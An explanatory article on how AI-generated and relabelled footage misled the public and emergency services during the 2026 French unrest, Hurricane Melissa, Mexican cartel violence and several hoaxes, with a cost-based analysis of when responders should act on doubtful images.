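# Synthetic video during civil unrest and emergencies, and the dismissal of real footage

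## What misleading footage in a crisis consists of

Misleading footage of a riot, disaster or attack is video, or a still image, that people falsely present as a record of the event. Some of it comes from generative AI models, and some is ordinary film of something else. Police, emergency services and journalists often have to act before anyone has checked the footage, and they can act on a fake or reject a real recording. In the French unrest of 17 October 2026, footage of real violence, AI-generated clips and old videos from other countries all reached the public within days of one another.

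By the government's count, 550,000 people joined 110 protests over conditions in schools and the cost of living. Some of the rallies did end in looting and clashes with police. Police made at least 2,400 arrests, according to *Eiffel Tower Did NOT Burn, Fall Down During October 2026 Protests* (2026), an article from the fact-checking site Lead Stories. *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* (Zaki, 2026), a survey of the false stories for the Swiss news site Blick, gives the figure as 2,628.

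### Synthetic, AI-altered and recycled footage

Synthetic footage is video that a generative AI model produced of an event no camera recorded. (Still images are identified as such.) One such clip, viewed more than six million times on X, appeared to show men hanging a Palestinian and a Jordanian flag on the Eiffel Tower. Posts described the men as illegal migrants. For *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, an Australian Associated Press fact-check, Lee and Summers ran the clip through Meta's identification tool, which found AI signatures in the file. The red-and-white pole at the summit also doesn't match the real tower, and the people on the top platform are too large for it. Activists did unfurl a smaller Palestinian flag on the first floor in May 2026, which may have helped the clip spread, but film of that protest looks nothing like it. A second synthetic video, which appeared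 on X on 18 October, showed the tower burning down, but live webcams showed it standing.

AI-altered footage starts as a real recording that someone then changes or "enhances" with AI, so part of what it shows was never filmed. The clearest French example is a still. A composite picture on X seemed to show one woman twice, once in front of a looted shop and once holding an English placard that welcomed refugees. *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (Lead Stories, 2026) traces both halves to their sources. The shop half is a genuine screenshot from a video that spread during the protests, in which the woman argues with the crowd and carries no sign. The placard half was made from a stock photograph of a demonstration near the French embassy in London in June 2016, which shows a different woman in the same blue sweater among the same signs. Such stills were already common by 19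 October, when *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) reported that popular accounts were mixing them, along with wholly invented ones, with real photographs of the marches. Elected politicians and a police union shared the altered and invented images without checking them.

Recycled footage is a genuine recording that someone presents as showing a different place, time or event. It needs no AI. One video of "mass looting" in France shows a crowd stripping a Nike store in Los Angeles in November 2023. Another, supposedly of looted goods on sale in French streets, shows street vendors in Madrid. Lee and Summers matched the metro entrance beside the vendors on Google Street View, and the video was online five days before the riots. Kliszcz (2026), in *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation*, adds that some posts reportedly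 reused material from protests in earlier years. The same clip can also be reused repeatedly with different captions. Euronews' *Polish rally video resurfaces as fake French protest footage* (2025) concerns a video that had already circulated with other misleading captions about a march in Warsaw before people relabelled it as French.

Recycled footage can be recent, and it can come from established news channels. On 24 October, during another day of protest, the French news channel CNews showed demonstrators covering their faces and told viewers that they were in Paris. The presenter said they were behaving like future rioters. They were actually activists in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The same day, the public news channel Franceinfo presented footage of water cannon in Albania as a live scene from Lyon. CNews said its control room had mixed up international video feeds.

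The word "deepfake" describes this footage poorly. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, examined 826 peer-reviewed papers and found a definition, stated or implied, in 659. Of those, 95.3% treated a deepfake as the transfer of one identity onto another, as in a face swap. Only 9.1% included changes to an original that keep the person's identity, and 5.9% included complete synthesis (a paper could count under more than one heading). The burning tower footage involves no face swap, and the Los Angeles robbery footage has no artificial content for software to detect.

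### The information gap

The information gap is the period in a crisis when people want more news than anyone has yet confirmed. One story from Paris shows what can fill it.

On the evening of 17 October Dominique Rizet, a consultant on police matters for the news channel BFMTV, said live on air that he had just read police information about an attack on a couple aged 80 at the Place de la République, in which the attackers had robbed them and left them almost naked. The story came without pictures, but on 18 October an account on X posted a still of an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) reported on 19 October that OpenAI's own verification tool showed that the company's software had produced the image. The image also carried a watermark, a hidden signal that lets matching software recognise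 generated media.

By then the picture was already spreading, and Zaki writes that it eventually reached 10 million views. Zaki also writes that BFMTV relayed the image, but Lead Stories describes a broadcast with only the spoken story over live street scenes, so the channel seems to have spread the rumour but not the picture. The fake is not evidence for or against a real attack on such a couple, but the Paris prosecutor's office had no complaint and no evidence of such an attack.

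Official facts were also scarce for days. The prefecture responsible for Marseille, the state's local authority, spoke of 30,000 looters in the city. City hall put the number at 1,000 to 1,500 and said the prefecture's estimate did not fit the surveillance video that city police had viewed. Kloetzli (2026), in *Réponses aux 8 fake news les plus répandues sur la mobilisation*, reports both figures. The article is openly hostile to the government, but the dispute does not depend on its politics. When two public authorities differ by a factor of twenty or more, viewers have little to check a dramatic clip against.

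The first hour matters most because that is when a control room decides whether to send people, but the fact-checks of the naked couple, the burning tower and the placard appeared one or two days after the posts they examined. Franceinfo corrected its Albanian pictures after three minutes and CNews after about fifteen, but a television station can trace its own feed, while a dispatcher usually cannot trace a stranger's upload.

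Misleading footage spreads faster when it provokes strong emotion. *London Calling To Stop Falling For Fake UK Protest Videos*, Payne's guide to AI-made clips of British demonstrations, describes videos built to provoke indignation and anger, with arrows pointing to the "like" and "share" buttons and requests that viewers comment with the name of their city. Money may add to the incentive, since X and TikTok pay eligible accounts according to the audience or engagement they attract, and these accounts gain more from being early than from being accurate. Payne documents the attempts to attract engagement but does not trace any payments, so it is unclear how much of this material people make for income.

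Copying then removes the context. TikTok labels some videos as AI-generated, X and Facebook have similar notices, and one of the British clips carried a comedy hashtag. These are attached to the original post, so when someone downloads the clip and uploads it elsewhere, the next viewer usually sees only the video and a new caption. This happened to the Madrid clip, which an earlier post on X had correctly described as showing vendors on a Madrid pavement.

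### What video generators could do by late 2026

By 2026 a person with no film-making skill could generate a short, realistic clip with sound by describing a scene in words. The British examples that Payne collected between May and July include imitation live television coverage with on-screen headlines, and a woman in a crowd who speaks to the camera. Some clips still contained mistakes. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) describes a clip of a supposed demonstration in which some protesters suddenly appear and others disappear into the people beside them. In a video from one of the TikTok accounts Payne cites, a woman has three hands.

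Visible glitches in known synthetic clips are weak evidence of what the best tools can do, because fact-checkers describe the clips they caught, and they are less likely to catch a clip without visible faults. The Manchester video also carried Google's invisible watermark, so the glitches were not the only sign that it was synthetic.

Cost was hardly a barrier to making synthetic video. In 2025 OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app free of charge, and a Google subscription at about $20 a month included short clips with sound from its Veo 3 model. Prices have changed since and depend on length and quality. But two of the accounts Payne found posted British protest videos among dozens of AI-generated women making romantic pitches, which suggests that an extra clip costs its maker very little. Reusing existing footage is cheaper still, since it takes only a new caption.

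### How much is synthetic and how much is recycled

The available counts do not reliably show what misleading footage in a crisis consists of. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checkers across Europe, reported a record for AI-generated disinformation in October 2025. Its *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) counts 1,722 fact-checks published that month by 32 member organisations. These cover every subject from immigration to Covid-19, and editors chose which ones to write, so a rise may reflect editors' interests as well as what circulates.

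*Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations* (Saillofest, 2026) reports a count by Alliance4Europe, an organisation that works against online disinformation, of posts about the French protests and violence between 11 and 18 October. About 3% of the posts in French blamed migrants or Islam, against nearly 19% of those in English. The gap is good evidence of how the story changed as it spread abroad, but not of who started the unrest. *Foreign actors exploited Europe's riots, did not start them* (Euronews, 2026) found no evidence that foreign powers had. The count also doesn't separate posts with invented footage from posts with relabelled footage or none.

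In a rough tally of the French cases described here, two of the six misleading videos are synthetic, both of the Eiffel Tower, and four are recycled footage from Los Angeles, Madrid and, in two cases, Tirana. The three still images, of the naked couple, the woman with the placard and an aerial view of Paris in flames, which the Australian Associated Press also examined, were all made wholly or partly with AI tools. Nine items that fact-checkers and journalists chose to write about are not a representative sample of what millions of people saw, but they are a reason not to assume that a false video of a riot was made with AI.

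### Two errors that pull against each other

Anyone who receives a clip in an emergency has to treat it as real or fake. Footage is real here if it shows the event it is supposed to show, and fake otherwise. A camera recording of a robbery is therefore fake if it is presented as a different event.

| | Treated as real | Treated as fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Footage is real** | Correct response | False dismissal |
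| **Footage is fake** | False alarm, if responders act on a fabricated emergency; otherwise a false belief or news report | Correct rejection |

A false alarm is a response by police, rescuers or infrastructure operators to an emergency that exists only in a fabricated image or video. A false dismissal is the rejection of authentic footage as fake, by mistake or on purpose. Even a sound check could easily lead to a false dismissal. For example, a viewer who learned that the placard composite contained an AI watermark might reject the whole picture, including the genuine scene outside the shop.

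Because the evidence in the first hour is poor, reducing false alarms (fakes accepted as real) tends to increase false dismissals (real clips rejected as fake). In an example with invented numbers, a control room receives 100 clips, 60 real and 40 fake, and cannot tell them apart with confidence. A lenient rule might accept 57 of the real clips and 16 of the fakes, which makes 16 false alarms and 3 false dismissals. A stricter rule, applied by the same staff to the same clips, might accept 42 real clips and 4 fakes, which makes 4 false alarms and 18 false dismissals. A general warning that AI images are circulating can push viewers towards the stricter rule without making them any better at telling the clips apart. *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (Boero, 2026) reports such a warning from President Emmanuel Macron on 21 October. The stricter rule benefits anyone embarrassed by a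 real recording, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Only better evidence reduces both the risk of believing fake footage and the risk of dismissing real footage. A webcam pointed at the Eiffel Tower can provide that evidence in seconds, but few side streets have one. Waiting for more evidence isn't neutral either, because an ambulance crew that stays in its garage while it waits is acting as if the clip were fake.

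How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let A be the harm from a false alarm, D the harm from a false dismissal and p the probability that the clip is real. Acting is better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p greater than A ÷ (A + D). If ignoring a real building collapse is nine times as bad as sending a crew for nothing, the crew should go once the chance that the clip is real passes one in ten. A news editor may be right to hold back the same clip even when the fire service is right to act on it, because a false report may reach millions and a delay of twenty minutes may harm nobody.

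## False alarms: when police and rescuers respond to an invented emergency

A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District late on 3 December 2025. At half past midnight, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks and bridges, learned of an AI-generated picture on social media that showed Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster with part of its wall collapsed and rubble on the ground. According to Misbar's *UK rail disruptions after AI-generated image bridge collapse circulates* (2025), the company immediately stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it.

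The UK bridge shown as damaged in an AI-manipulated photo was intact. Its closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. Wilkins adds in *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax* that the delays affected trains as far north as Scotland.

The picture was a still photo. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) describes it as AI-edited, so it was probably a real view of the bridge with the damage added. Two weeks later, on 17 December, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the photo's origin remained unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation.

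Wilkins writes that rail officials took the picture at face value. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, instead told Parliament that Network Rail had handled it like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). He had an interest in defending the company, but stopping the trains fits either account, because staff only had to think the picture might be real to stop them.

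### A wolf in the wrong district

On 8 April 2026 a wolf named Neukgu dug under a fence at O-World, a zoo in the South Korean city of Daejeon. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*, police allege that a 40-year-old man then used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photograph of a city street and posted the result in a company group chat.

The search authorities believed the picture. Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun* reports that the city government texted residents an alert that the wolf had gone towards the O-World intersection, and that city and fire officials used the picture in their briefings. Search teams left the hills near the zoo to look for the wolf in Sajung-dong, an urban neighbourhood, but it wasn't there.

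Police later said the fake image had delayed the wolf's capture by "as many as nine days", as quoted in The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026). The whole hunt lasted nine days, so that figure holds only if searchers would otherwise have caught the wolf on the first day. Hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops would have been looking for the real wolf anyway, but the fake took search time away from the right place. How much time is unknown. The hunt ended on 17 April after a tip about a sighting in a park, so a rule of ignoring tips from the public would have avoided the wasted search but might also have left the wolf at large.

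Police arrested the man the following week on a charge of obstructing official duties by deception. He admitted it and told them he had done it for fun.

### A video shown to a deputy in Florida

In both Lancaster and Daejeon, the fake was a single picture. The clearest case involving a video is a much smaller incident, described in the Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026). On 24 March 2026, a man in a shop in Lake Mary, Florida, told a sheriff's deputy that he had seen people getting into the deputy's patrol car. He showed the deputy a phone video, about three seconds long, of two people entering the car. The deputy checked the car and found nothing missing or disturbed. Investigators then watched the shop's surveillance recordings and saw that nobody had gone near the car. Detectives concluded that the man had fabricated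 the video, probably with AI.

The man filmed the encounter and posted an edited clip on social media. News 6's *Law enforcement warns of growing concern over AI pranks* (2026) describes the clip, in which he tells the deputy searching the car that he probably just left it unlocked.

The deputy lost a few minutes, but the man faces two felony charges, for fabricating physical evidence and for unlawful use of a two-way communications device, and two misdemeanour charges for false reports to police. A federal task force officer arrested him in Puerto Rico on 8 April. The sheriff's office gave his bond as $7,000.

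Police elsewhere in Florida knew the same man. A West Palm Beach police report obtained by News 6 (*It was very real*, 2026) describes him showing someone an AI-generated video of a man being dragged away at a petrol station. If that person had called the police, the response would have been far larger than one deputy walking to a car park.

### Pictures of intruders

A prank that spread on TikTok in October 2025 also led to police callouts. The prankster uses an AI image editor to add a dishevelled man to a photograph of their own home, sends the image to a relative, and posts the relative's panicked reaction online. Najib (2025) reports in *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* that police departments in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin issued warnings.

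A mother in Fountain, Colorado, called 911 on 15 October after her daughter texted that a strange man had just walked in and asked to use the toilet, sent a photograph of him, and then stopped replying. KRDO's *Police warn against viral AI intruder prank* (2025) reports that every available officer and detective went to the house. Particle.news' *Fountain Police Mobilize After AI ‘Homeless Man’ Prank Triggers False Burglary Call* puts the number at ten officers and several detectives. Nobody answered when the officers knocked, and they were preparing to break in when the daughter opened the door and told them it was a prank.

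The daughter faced no charges. The department explained that her mother had honestly believed she was in danger, and that the daughter would have risked a charge of false reporting only if she had called 911 herself, knowing the picture was fake. A week earlier, police in North Bethesda, Maryland, had handled a very similar case differently. A husband reported that his wife had sent him a photograph of a stranger on their couch, and eight police cars sped to the house. Officers found the wife sitting there with a phone on a tripod pointed at the front door. According to NewsNation's *Woman charged after using AI image in false police report*, police charged her with making a false statement about an emergency and a false statement to a state official, although her husband had reported the intruder. She was released on a $10,000 unsecured bond.

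The same prank led a parent in England to make an emergency call to Dorset Police. *AI 'Homeless Man' Prank in China Triggers Police Response* (Zhu, 2025) describes an emergency response in Anhui Province. To test her husband's reaction, a woman there had sent him the picture while he was out at dinner.

Other people have faked a danger to themselves. In Qinghai, in western China, a man used AI to make a still image of himself apparently attempting suicide in the Yellow River, to frighten his wife. Police launched a full-scale search and detained him. The only details come from OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai*, a short machine-written summary that gives no headcount, duration or cost for the search. A second OECD summary, *Indian Teen Uses AI-Generated Images to Fake Kidnapping for Ransom* (2026), describes a school student in Uttar Pradesh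 with online gaming debts who staged his own kidnapping and used AI-generated stills of injuries to demand money from his father. Police mobilised and he turned up safe.

In the household cases where the caller is known, that person believed the emergency was real. A dispatcher who listens for signs of a hoax in the caller's voice hears real fear, because the person who knows the emergency is fake isn't on the line.

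### When it is right to respond to a doubtful image

A dispatcher can also use the ambulance crew's rule of responding once the chance of a real emergency passes a threshold, and can set that threshold based on the cost of a response.

Let p be the probability that the report is real, L the loss that responding would prevent if it is, and C the loss that responding causes. Responding causes the loss C whether or not the emergency is real, so it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C ÷ L.

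Suppose, using invented figures, that closing and inspecting a railway bridge costs £50,000 and, if the bridge is damaged, prevents an accident costing £20 million in deaths, injuries and damage. Since £50,000 is 0.25% of £20 million, the operator should close the bridge once the chance that the damage is real passes 0.25%, or one in 400. An operator who is 99% sure that the picture is fake should still stop the trains, because a 1% chance of losing £20 million is an expected loss of £200,000, four times the cost of closing and inspecting the bridge.

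The real cost of a closure may be lower than £50,000. A ministerial reply in Moylan's *Written Question* gives figures for trespass on the railway, which also stops trains. The 13,921 incidents in 2025/26 caused delays costing about £85.5 million, or roughly £6,100 per incident. At that cost, the threshold falls to about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. A ninety-minute closure with 32 delayed services probably costs more than the average trespass, but even a £200,000 closure would be worthwhile if the chance were above 1%.

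L includes only the loss that a response can still prevent. If a search of the river could prevent only a tenth of the £20 million loss, the threshold would be ten times higher, at 2.5%.

Hoaxes lower p, but only a great many of them would change the decision. In this example, p would fall to one in 400 if pranksters sent 399 fakes for every real report. Responding to all 400 would then cost £20 million, the same as ignoring the real one. With fewer fakes, responding to every report costs less than responding to none.

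The calculation is weak because C, the cost of sending a crew, depends on how many crews are free. When several are free, sending one uses fuel and staff time and delays some trains. Sending the last one also means the next caller may have to wait. Say there is a 30% chance that another real emergency comes in while the last crew is away, and that the wait would add £1 million to the harm. That adds £300,000 to the cost of sending the crew, bringing it to £350,000 and raising the threshold from 0.25% to 1.75%. A dispatcher would then be wrong to send the last crew to a picture with a 0.5% chance of being real, though sending one would have been right with four crews free.

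Most of the harm from false alarms therefore comes from how many there are. The Fountain department's spokeswoman told KRDO that no other calls came in while officers were at the house, but that anyone calling with a real emergency would have had to wait longer.

### What a dispatcher can check

Checking a report before responding saves the cost of a response if the report proves fake, but it delays help if the report is real. In the bridge example, suppose that the chance of real damage is 1% and that ten minutes of checking would expose nine fakes in ten. Waiting then saves about £45,000 on average, against an expected loss of £200,000 if the delay let the whole loss happen. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay would let less than about 22% of the loss happen. Ten minutes matter little when inspecting an empty track, but could matter enormously if a train is already on its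 way.

Network Rail responds to a report and checks it at the same time. According to the minister, staff slow or stop trains and go out to inspect while the company compares the report with information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure. This works well on a railway because stopping a train is quick and reversible. Breaking down a front door is neither quick nor reversible, so it is more important for police to check a report on the way to a house.

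A check is useful only if a real emergency and a fake would give different results. The obvious first step is to call back, and a clear answer from the supposed victim can end the matter. Silence is harder to interpret. In Fountain, the daughter's silence alarmed first her mother and then the officers at the door, but pranksters who want a reaction also have a reason not to answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone in real danger would fail to answer nine times in ten and a prankster five times in ten. Silence would then multiply the odds of a real emergency by only 1.8. A report with a 10% chance of being real would rise to about 17%, which is far from proof.

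Fixed cameras are better evidence because the prankster usually doesn't control them. The Florida shop's cameras settled the question of the patrol car. In Daejeon, police found their suspect partly by comparing the wolf picture with recordings from cameras around the zoo. If those cameras also covered the intersection, the same comparison on the first day could have shown that no wolf had passed. The person who receives a prank image may have cameras too. PetaPixel's *‘AI Homeless Man’ Photo Trend on TikTok is Wasting Police Time* reproduces a post by a woman who played an intruder prank and was amused that the victim could have checked the house cameras at any time.

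Another way to check is to send one unit ahead. The deputy only had to walk to the car park. Sending one car to a reported burglary leaves the others free, although a single officer is at greater risk if the intruder is real. That risk is a good reason to send several cars to a house with a silent occupant, which is why these pranks take up so many officers.

Other callers provide strong evidence if they saw the event themselves. A wolf at a busy junction in daytime should prompt several calls from people in different places, though a bridge damaged at midnight might prompt none. Calls from people who all saw the same post count as one report.

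Accurate checks can still mislead police, as a case in Lawrence, Kansas, involving a cloned voice and no images shows. According to City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025), a woman told dispatchers that a man had a gun to her mother's head and was demanding money. She had received a call from her mother's number and heard her mother's voice. Her brother had received the same call, and their mother was not answering her phone. Officers tracked the phone to the mother's workplace and were preparing to surround the building when the phone moved. They then spotted her car on the road with a man and a woman inside. The location data was correct, but seeing the two in a car could not show whether this was a kidnapping or an ordinary drive. The brother's call did not independently confirm his sister's because both were part of the same fraud.

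Running the picture through an AI detector has a similar limitation, even if the detector is accurate. Someone in real danger could send a genuine photograph that a phone app had sharpened with AI, so correctly detecting AI use would be little help in deciding whether the intruder was real.

### What police tell the public

After the intruder pranks, police aimed most of their advice at relatives rather than dispatchers. Dorset Police asked people who receive such pictures to try to check that they are not a prank before dialling 999. The Fountain department told people to question the relative or roommate first and warn them that they would call 911 next, which gives a prankster a last chance to admit it.

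That warning takes a few seconds and gives a prankster a strong reason to confess. But if the danger is real, the person may be hiding or unable to reach the phone, and waiting for a reply delays the police. The advice is sensible if it means sending one quick message and then calling. If it means that a parent should be convinced the danger is real before calling, it leaves the decision to someone who is frightened and has no access to street cameras or patrol cars. A parent who is 95% sure that the picture is a joke should still call, because a 5% chance that an intruder is alone with their child is far more than enough to justify it.

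In Massachusetts, the penalty for knowingly sending emergency services to an invented incident can be two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine, according to Police1 and Particle.news. Such a law can deter the maker of a fake picture, but the threat has to reach the right person. If honest callers also came to fear prosecution, some would hesitate to report real intruders. The Fountain department's explanation that the mother had done nothing wrong is useful to other parents deciding whether to call.

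The procedure the minister described gives dispatchers the clearest rule in any of these cases. Staff treat an image from a stranger as they would a phone call from a stranger, and how much evidence they need depends on how serious the event would be. They do not have to judge whether AI made the image. The minister's answer does not cover the harder situation in which many such reports arrive at once and there are too few crews to inspect them all.

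### Riots

None of these false alarms took place during a riot. The synthetic clips from the French unrest drew millions of views, but the fact-checks of them cover what the public believed, not where the police went. The most worrying kind of false alarm would be a commander moving officers across a city because of a synthetic video. Such cases might be rare, or they might happen without becoming public.

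Police in a riot have plenty of information of their own. They have officers on many streets and can often watch through city cameras, as the city police in Marseille did with the looting. A commander who sees a clip of a burning police station can radio the station to check.

People who make dramatic videos also tend to want an audience more than a police response. In November 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security publicised the case of an internet user who had made an AI video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie breaking apart as visitors fled. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that the maker wanted attention and followers, and describes public panic and criminal measures against the maker, but no rescue operation. Each intruder still, by contrast, went to one person with a strong reason to call the police, and showed a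 danger at an address that person knew.

Differences in publicity may also explain some of the gap. Passengers notice cancelled trains, and police announce pranks to discourage more of them. If police send twenty officers to the wrong street for fifteen minutes, the only record might be an entry in an internal log, which few forces would want to publish. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that no such diversion has happened.

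If responders are sent to an invented emergency, the fake will probably be less spectacular than a burning Eiffel Tower. It would be much harder to rule out a short clip of a fire in a side street, sent to the emergency number by a worried relative with an address attached. The clip would also arrive when most crews were already busy and the threshold for sending another was at its highest. In the invented example, the last free crew should stay where it is unless the chance of a real fire is above 1.75%. The estimated chance could be lower than that even for a genuine clip, if it came from a street with no cameras and no one else had called.

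## Disaster warnings and residents' decisions

People in the path of a hurricane, a fire or a bombing raid have to decide whether to stay or leave, usually with less information than a control room has. Decades of disaster research have found that many people who receive an official warning still take no protective action, as *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), a proposal for a new alert system, points out. People tend to look for confirmation before acting, and many now look for it on their phones.

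Synthetic footage can affect residents' decisions by making the danger look worse or milder than it is. In large amounts, it can push official messages out of view, and people who know that fakes are circulating may doubt a genuine warning. A video that exaggerates a flood may frighten one person into leaving in time and lead another to stay, believing the roads are already under water.

### Hurricane Melissa

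Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm with sustained winds of 295 km/h. Forecasters had predicted the storm, which gave residents time to prepare and other people time to make fakes.

Misleading clips of Hurricane Melissa appeared at least two days before landfall. On 26 October a TikTok user posted a compilation with a caption saying the storm was hitting Jamaica "right now". PolitiFact's *These clips don't show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* traces some of its scenes to Oklahoma, Italy and Mexico. The same day another TikTok account posted a synthetic video of the storm's eye seen through an aeroplane window. Its maker labelled it as a simulation, according to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*, but it then circulated on Facebook, X and Instagram as real footage. The Independent's *Hurricane Melissa viral video is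 not real* puts the clip's audience in the millions.

By 27 October there were dozens of synthetic videos about Hurricane Melissa, most with the visible watermark of OpenAI's Sora. AFP's *AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* (2025) describes invented newscasts, severe flooding and sharks in the water, but also clips of people with strong Jamaican accents partying, swimming and jet skiing as the storm approached. In one, an old man shouts at the hurricane that he won't "move for a little breeze". For someone in a low-lying house, clips like these are more dangerous than the others because they make staying look normal. Some viewers thought the old man was real. One prayed for his home and his mango tree, and another asked him to post updates on his property.

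Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* covers such clips through the day of landfall, when power cuts stopped many Jamaicans from posting their own footage.

| Clip | Kind | Reported views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation captioned as the storm hitting Jamaica, 26 October | Recycled | 1.8 million by the next afternoon | PolitiFact |
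| Eye of the storm from an aeroplane window, 26 October | Synthetic | Millions | The Independent |
| TikTok's top result for the storm for part of 28 October | Mostly recycled | More than 1.3 million | Eurovision News Spotlight |
| Unlabelled clip carrying Google's invisible watermark | Synthetic | Almost 500,000 | Eurovision News Spotlight |
| Roof blowing off a house | Recycled | More than 370,000 on X | Eurovision News Spotlight |

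None of these figures separates viewers in Jamaica from viewers elsewhere. The country has fewer than three million people, so most of the views probably came from people abroad who had no decision to make about the storm. The TikTok search result is better evidence that false footage made official messages harder to find, because anyone who searched for the hurricane on TikTok at that time saw old footage of other storms first. It is not known how many Jamaicans did so, or whether any of them missed a warning as a result.

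TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen synthetic videos, along with several accounts, after AFP reported them. That number depends on what AFP's journalists found and reported, so it is a poor measure of how many such videos there were.

Dana Morris Dixon, Jamaica's information minister, said that many of the videos arriving in her WhatsApp groups were fake and that people should listen to official channels. She and other ministers held a joint press briefing that day to give out correct information. Chan and Sobhan (2025), in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, add that the government and the US National Hurricane Center were both posting updates. The advice is practical because frightened people don't have to judge each clip themselves, but it depends on a channel that they trust and can still reach when the power fails.

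The spread of AI clips during Hurricane Melissa also appeared to leave people questioning a genuine Hurricane Hunters video, according to The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*. The article doesn't say how many people doubted the video and quotes none of them. The Hurricane Hunters are US Air Force Reserve crews who fly into storms to take measurements for the National Hurricane Center, and 403rd Wing's *Hurricane Hunters gather data from Melissa* (2025) records a flight into Melissa's eye on 27 October.

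The mistake is easy to understand because the synthetic clip and the genuine footage both showed the inside of the same storm from an aircraft. In Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage*, a meteorology lecturer makes one good argument against the synthetic clip, which is that a commercial airliner cannot fly high enough to look down on such a storm. A viewer who remembers only that planes can't film a hurricane's eye will also reject the Air Force video, although its crew flew through the eye, well below the cloud tops. The US weather agency NOAA responded to the fake by publishing authentic footage from its own aircraft, which gave viewers something to compare it with.

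A Jamaican who thought the Air Force video was fake could still believe the forecast and the evacuation advice. Accounts of the storm include no identified case of someone staying in danger because of a video. Amy McGovern, a University of Oklahoma meteorologist, told AFP that fake content would eventually lead to deaths, a prediction about future storms.

### The airport in Guadalajara

On 22 February 2026 Nemesio Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, died after a shootout with Mexican soldiers. The cartel retaliated in about 20 states with roadblocks, arson and gunfights, and more than 70 people died. Videos of passengers running in panic through Guadalajara's airport then spread, along with reports that gunmen had seized it. Outlets including the newspaper La Jornada reported armed men there, according to Mexico News Daily's *Airlines suspend some Jalisco flights due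 to security concerns*.

The videos of the panic were genuine. Reuters' *L004-MEXICO PANICO EN EL AEROPUERTO TRAS MUERTE NARCO* (2026) matched the flooring and shop signs to file pictures of the terminal and confirmed the date from a livestream. But gunmen had not taken the airport. Its operator said nothing had happened inside and the footage showed "hysteria among passengers". The footage therefore showed a real stampede, but it was fake, in the sense used earlier, when presented as evidence of a takeover.

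AI-generated still images made the false story more believable. Mexico News Daily's *Fake fires, real fear* identifies two images apparently made with AI, one of an airliner burning on the Guadalajara tarmac and one of a burning church in the resort of Puerto Vallarta. AFP (2026) also identifies an AI-generated aerial view of Puerto Vallarta with many buildings in flames. The cartel had burned vehicles and damaged businesses there, so the picture exaggerated a real attack. AFP found that a dozen such images and videos had been shared more than 38,500 times.

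A rough count by the university Tecnológico de Monterrey, which the government presented at a press briefing, found between 200 and 500 inaccurate posts, up to 30 of which had more than 100,000 views. Of the inaccurate posts, nearly 25% were fabricated or manipulated with AI, 35% to 40% lacked context, and at least 25% were misleading.

Some people in Guadalajara believed that the airport had been overrun. In *What the El Mencho Killing Deepfakes Revealed About Information in a Crisis*, Hingle (2026) describes being in a WhatsApp group of technology policy students when a classmate in the city reported this and forwarded videos. Everyone in the group believed him. Hingle later learned that several of the most widely shared videos were synthetic or came from elsewhere, but doesn't establish which of the forwarded videos were.

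Zol FM (2026) attributes the airport stampede to detonations outside the perimeter that sent people running from the forecourt into the terminal, while Serendipia's *Violence after the death of El Mencho* blames fear spread on social media. Vehicles were also burning within sight of the terminal. Passengers who heard explosions and saw smoke had reason to run even without false posts.

There is one first-hand statement that false posts changed what people did. Sarai Olguín, a 22-year-old student in Guadalajara, told Associated Press (2026) that the posts had helped keep people off the streets, which she said was good in a way. But the authorities were also telling people to stay indoors. The U.S. State Department's *Security Alert Update 5* (2026), for example, urged American citizens in the affected areas to shelter in place. Residents who stayed at home may have been responding to the advice,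 the rumours or the sound of gunfire.

Exaggeration did little harm in this respect because it encouraged people to stay indoors, which was the right action. If the same posts had persuaded families to drive out of the city, they would have met some of the 252 roadblocks Serendipia counted across the country. In a wildfire, a fake that kept people indoors could kill them.

### Forged alerts and distrusted warnings

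*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that during the Israeli and US attacks on Iran in June 2025, AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the state's own. Israel also sent evacuation notices to residents of Tehran. Some described the area vaguely or inaccurately, and others came at night during a communications blackout. Residents had to work out whether a message was a trick or the only warning they would get of a bombardment.

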